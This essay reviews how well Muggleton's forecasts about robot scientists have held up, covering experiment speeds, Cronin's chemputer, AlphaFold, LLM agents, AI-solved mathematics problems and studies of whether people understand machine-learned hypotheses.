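### Milliseconds were never close

The forecast was least accurate about speed. Robots now run experiments at a high rate, but that can come from running many slow experiments at the same time.

| System | Experiments | Average interval | Time for one experiment or cycle |
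|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Up to 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | About 4 days |
| Mobile chemist | 688 in 8 days | 17 minutes | Longer than the interval, because it worked in batches |
| Towing tank | 100,000 in a year | 5 minutes | About 5 minutes or less |
| Genesis, as planned | 1,000 cycles a day | 86 seconds | About a day |

The last row's thousand cycles a day in a thousand bioreactors comes to one cycle per bioreactor per day, the same rate as the yeast robot in 2004. King's team plans to gain speed by adding equipment, while Muggleton expected to gain it by shrinking the equipment. Adding equipment is not equivalent to shrinking it, because experiments that run at the same time cannot use one another's results.

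Waiting for cells to grow is still the main obstacle in biology. Bjurström and colleagues, for example, took their yeast samples after roughly 12 and 24 hours. Working without living cells helps a good deal. Ginkgo's robots made proteins in a mixture of cell machinery, which still needs time to make the protein but avoids having to "wait for the cell to grow up", as co-founder Reshma Shetty told Scientific American in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

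Some chemical reactions finish in milliseconds, and tiny droplets mix and heat quickly, but the equipment around them is slower. Valves have to open, liquid has to travel to the detector, and a flow reactor has to flush out the old mixture before a new one gives a clean reading. Measurement alone can take far longer than the target. Genesis's mass spectrometer takes five seconds (5,000 milliseconds) per sample, even though it skips the usual slow step of separating the chemicals first. Tiukova and colleagues believed its planned rate of 10,000 measurements a day was higher than that of any existing system.

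The towing tank's average of five minutes is about 300,000 times longer than a millisecond and about 300 times longer than the "sub-second" cycle Muggleton proposed in 2008. Physicists can run much faster loops on lasers and electronic devices, where nothing has to grow, mix or flow. But Muggleton was forecasting robots for biology and chemistry, where his prediction was wrong in 2016 and is still wrong in 2026.

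### A chemical machine that follows programs

The prediction about the chemical machine proved more accurate, although Muggleton and Zauner had hedged it more heavily. Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow built a "chemputer", a set of ordinary flasks, filters, separators and evaporators joined by pumps and valves. A chemist writes the recipe as a program, and the machine carries it out by moving liquids between the modules, heating, stirring and purifying. Steiner and colleagues used it to make three drugs, including sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra, with yields and purities similar to those of manual work (*Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system driven by a chemical programming language*, 2019).

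The chemputer is recognisably Muggleton's programmable chemical machine, but its mechanism is more conventional. Its program is text on an electronic computer instead of a row of chemicals on a conveyor belt, and the chemicals stay in bottles until the program uses them. It also fills a bench with glassware, whereas the Microsoft roadmap described a laboratory on a chip.

Cronin's group has since made the comparison with Turing explicit. In *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, Gahler and colleagues (2025) argue that the Chemputer can carry out any procedure written as a series of basic chemical operations, because its language allows repetition and conditional steps. They demonstrated this using colours to represent the much larger range of possible chemicals.

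The argument is sound about control, but it proves less about chemistry than the word "universality" suggests. Any machine run by an ordinary computer can use that computer's ability to follow arbitrary programs. The chemputer usefully adds the ability to measure what is in the flask and choose the next step based on the result. It still needs the right starting materials and reactions that work, and no program can supply a route to a molecule that no human or machine knows how to make. It also does not simulate cells, as Muggleton hoped his machine would.

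The chemical part of Muggleton's idea, in which a robot makes its own compounds inside its experimental loop, now works, though mostly in machines that look for better recipes. Eve used a library of purchased compounds. Leonov and colleagues (2024) came closer in *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*, with a chemputer that ran a reaction, analysed the product and adjusted the conditions, raising yields by up to 50% over 25 to 50 rounds. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, also makes the compounds it studies.

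| Prediction | At its date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop experimentation becomes important | True in a few fields by 2020 | True in many fields, mostly for optimisation |
| First microfluidic robot scientist | Not by 2016, except as a recipe-finder | Genesis still under construction |
| Cycle time falls to milliseconds | Not by 2016 | No; usually minutes to days |
| Programmable chemical machine supplies compounds | No date given; a chemputer made three drugs by 2020 | Partly true, for a limited range of chemistry |

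## Does AI now exceed human limits in science, and do people still understand the results?

By 2020 AI had made a major advance in biology, but with a different kind of machine from the one Muggleton expected. That November, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives its average score on 96 targets as 0.88 out of 1. Its typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

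Biologists originally hoped to calculate these shapes from physics. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) calls that approach "theoretically very appealing", but it took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. AlphaFold relies more on statistics. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so comparing related proteins gives clues to their shape. The network learned to combine these clues with structures already measured in laboratories.

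AlphaFold clearly exceeds people at forming one kind of hypothesis, the predicted structure of a protein. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, experiments had provided structures for only 35% of human proteins, and in many cases for only a fragment of the protein. King says AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million structures. But AlphaFold does not choose experiments, carry them out or revise its predictions afterwards, so King does not count it as an AI scientist.

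AlphaFold also fits only part of Muggleton's claim that scientists would increasingly make discoveries with machine learning that produces comprehensible hypotheses. A biologist can inspect and test a predicted structure, but cannot read how the network arrived at it. In 2006, Muggleton and his co-authors cited readable rules about families of protein folds as a success for inductive logic programming. AlphaFold achieved much more in the same field without any such rules.

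### Readable hypotheses from unreadable machines

Language models have since made readable hypotheses common, in a way Muggleton did not forecast. Their inner workings are as opaque as AlphaFold's, but they can generate hypotheses in ordinary English.

One example is Robin, a group of language-model agents that search the literature and analyse data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. Researchers tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for another eye disease. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible mechanism.

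Robin formed the hypotheses and planned the tests, while people did the laboratory work. The study did not give eye specialists the same task, so it does not show that Robin did better than they would have. An effect on cells in a dish also does not show that a drug will help patients. King warns more generally that such systems can invent references and propose hypotheses that sound plausible but have no experimental support.

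AI systems' most likely advantage is breadth of reading. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining findings about blood viscosity from two sets of papers. No publication had directly connected fish oil to the syndrome. This is close to the limit Muggleton described in 2006, since the evidence was available but nobody had seen how it fitted together. A system that can read both sets of papers has a better chance of noticing such a link.

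### Why mathematics moved faster

The clearest cases of AI going beyond what people had managed are in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that it does not, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof.

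People chose the problem, and they may also have contributed to the solution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute does not affect whether the proof is correct, but if Buckmaster is right, the agents were better than people at working out a proof, though perhaps not at thinking of the approach. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI and needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

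The division of labour is clearer in a paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight, such as distance. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. In a passage that Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". AI exceeded people in forming these ideas, and the researchers' own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

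*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

AI can work faster in mathematics than in laboratory science mainly because mathematicians settle claims by proof, while laboratory scientists need physical experiments. A proof-checking program breaks an argument into steps so small that it can test each one mechanically. An agent can therefore try an idea, find the faulty step and try again without buying chemicals or waiting for yeast to grow. This gives mathematics the short cycle time that Muggleton hoped to achieve in the laboratory with microfluidic chips. Thousands of agents can also work at once, and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

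A checked proof is also more conclusive than an experiment. Adam had to repeat each growth test many times, and the 2004 robot could not match most of the genes it studied to a single enzyme. Once a proof passes checking, no rival hypotheses remain, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

AI research falls between mathematics and biology because its experiments run quickly on computers, but their results can be noisy and open to interpretation. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had the model Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

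TasteVal is the closest modern equivalent of the 2004 trial, in which the robot tied with the best of nine graduates at choosing yeast experiments. TasteVal was harder because the opponents were experts and the tasks did not come with a list of hypotheses. It is the best evidence here that AI exceeds people both in forming hypotheses and in deciding how to test them. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency had been doubling about every three months, which suggests that models matched the best experts only about four months earlier.

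### Michie's criteria

None of these results shows whether people understand what the machines have found. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a way to judge this, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. His weak criterion requires only that a program's predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to express its hypotheses in symbols, such as logical rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires the program to teach a hypothesis to people so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

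*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes Michie's cautionary account of a chess machine that defended an endgame by looking up the correct moves in an enormous table. International Masters who tried to beat it found its moves so strange that they were left "grasping air". The table gave the right move in each position, but no principle that a player could learn and use elsewhere. *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that most modern machine learning, including the Go program AlphaGo, meets only the weak criterion.

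Muggleton and colleagues ran what they called the first demonstration of the ultra-strong criterion. They gave 43 cognitive science students a family tree disguised as a chemistry problem, with "grandparent" as the hidden rule. Of the 22 students who had to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after reading the four-line rule that a logic program had learned from the same examples.

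Some of that gain could have come from practice, since these students took the test twice. A second group of 21 read the rule without attempting the problem first and scored 4.33, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the rule. But the rule was short, and the students already knew Prolog, the language it was written in. The test also measured whether they could apply the rule, which is easier than understanding why it is correct.

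Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a new discovery may be harder to understand. Muggleton and colleagues showed 78 students rules that defined family relations without giving the relations meaningful names. Students who recognised one of the rules as "ancestor" scored 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, while those who named it wrongly scored 3.08. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer, or stronger students may have done better at both recognising it and answering. A scientist reading a rule for a new concept would have no familiar name for it.

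### When explanations do harm

A readable rule can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses but found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They then disguised it as a game about capturing islands. In the main comparison, 29 online participants learned from examples alone, and another 29 also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

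The explanations made no difference in positions where the player could win in one move. They improved performance when winning took two moves (p = 0.028) and harmed it when winning took three (p = 0.005). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, so the evidence of harm was stronger than the evidence of benefit.

Ai and colleagues explained this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and saves more mental effort than it costs to apply. They measured the difficulty of learning by the number of possible rules a person might have to search through:

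Number of possible rules = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of lines in the rule, m is the number of templates for a line, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the maximum number of conditions per line. In the island game, m was 4 and p and j were both 2, so each extra line multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. A two-line rule is one of 1,024, a four-line rule is one of about a million, and the seven-line rule for winning in three moves is one of about 34 billion.

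The same kind of growth led Muggleton to argue in 2006 that biologists needed machines. It seems to limit both what people can find on their own and what they can learn from a machine. But Ai and colleagues assumed that people learn by searching through possible rules and estimated the limit from participants' answers in the same trial, so the experiment did not test the limit independently.

Breaking a complex rule into stages may help people understand it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes that people can use each concept they learn to build the next, which shortens the new rule and leaves fewer possibilities to consider. In the study, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method of sorting a list.

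Language models have not yet solved the problem. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to teach people the principle behind the 2004 robot, which is to choose the test that best divides the remaining hypotheses. Participants looked for a fault in an electrical circuit, then tried similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists. The researchers had built the circuits from part of the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, so this task was a disguised version of the robot's.

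Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had no explanation, 62 had explanations that language models wrote from a logic program's rules, and 42 had short ones by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three problems. Yet a panel of three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated machine-written explanations above the handmade ones from earlier studies. The result shows that language models can rate an explanation highly even when it doesn't help people. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well, the short expert explanations did help with the circuits. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might teach better.

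### Readable hypotheses about genes

Muggleton's group has continued to pursue readable hypotheses in biology. In October 2025, Ai and colleagues published the journal version of their work on a logic program that recovers deleted gene functions in *E. coli*. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the program had 1,295 hypotheses and 697 possible experiments to choose from for each missing function. It needed 3 experiments to reach perfect predictions, while random choice needed 25. Ai and colleagues estimate that the tenfold saving on nutrients came to only about £34 per gene function, assuming one gram of each nutrient.

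Three yes-or-no results can divide hypotheses into at most eight groups, so they cannot single out one of 1,295 unless most of the others make the same predictions or the program already assigns them a lower probability. Ai and colleagues counted a function as recovered when the model predicted every simulated experiment correctly. They ran this test on only two genes, because the other genes whose loss affected growth gave the same result on every medium.

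A second test went beyond what the 2004 robot could do. Sometimes two enzymes do the same job, so removing either gene alone has no visible effect and the experimenter has to remove both. Ai and colleagues deleted one such function, for the gene tyrB, and let the program choose among 3,927 experiments on single genes and pairs. It usually recovered the function within 20 experiments, whereas random choice never did within 64. The results for pairs all came from simulation, so the program was still rediscovering a known function.

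The program's answer is a single line linking a gene to an enzyme, which any biologist in the field can read and test. It therefore meets Michie's strong criterion, but Ai and colleagues did not test whether it made biologists better at anything. A biologist can read that line but cannot keep track of the thousands of reactions the program uses to work out its consequences. The readable model was also right less often on real growth data (88.7%) than the standard numerical method (93.4%), mainly because it could not predict growth that slowed without stopping.

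### Is an accurate black box enough?

Muggleton's condition, that automation must not come at the expense of human understanding, implies that science loses something important when it relies on models nobody can understand. AlphaFold is good evidence that the loss can be small. To work out a protein's structure from X-rays, crystallographers have to reconstruct information that the measurement does not capture, often by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which a prediction provided that starting point after every candidate from the database of known structures had failed. The crystallographers did not need to know how the network made its prediction, because they could check whether it fitted their data.

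Those cases also show how important it is to check predictions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues argue in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023) that the predictions speed up experimental work on structures but do not replace it. When a prediction is wrong, a readable model makes the mistake easier to find and correct. Biologists could trace Adam's probable mistake, for example, to control mechanisms missing from its model. An experiment can also show that a neural network's prediction is wrong, but the network has no readable rule that people could correct.

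Opaque models are therefore safest where people can check each result independently, for example with X-ray data or a formal proof. They are riskier where the decisive test is slow, as it is for a drug like ripasudil, which would need trials in patients. Readable hypotheses are more valuable in such cases because specialists can look for mistakes before the trial begins. But the island game shows that a readable hypothesis can still be too complex to help.

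The paper on spanning trees suggests a compromise in which an opaque system produces the idea and people explain it so that others can follow. This preserves understanding, but every result takes expert time. If AI continues to solve major problems at the rate of 2026, there may be too few people to explain the results.
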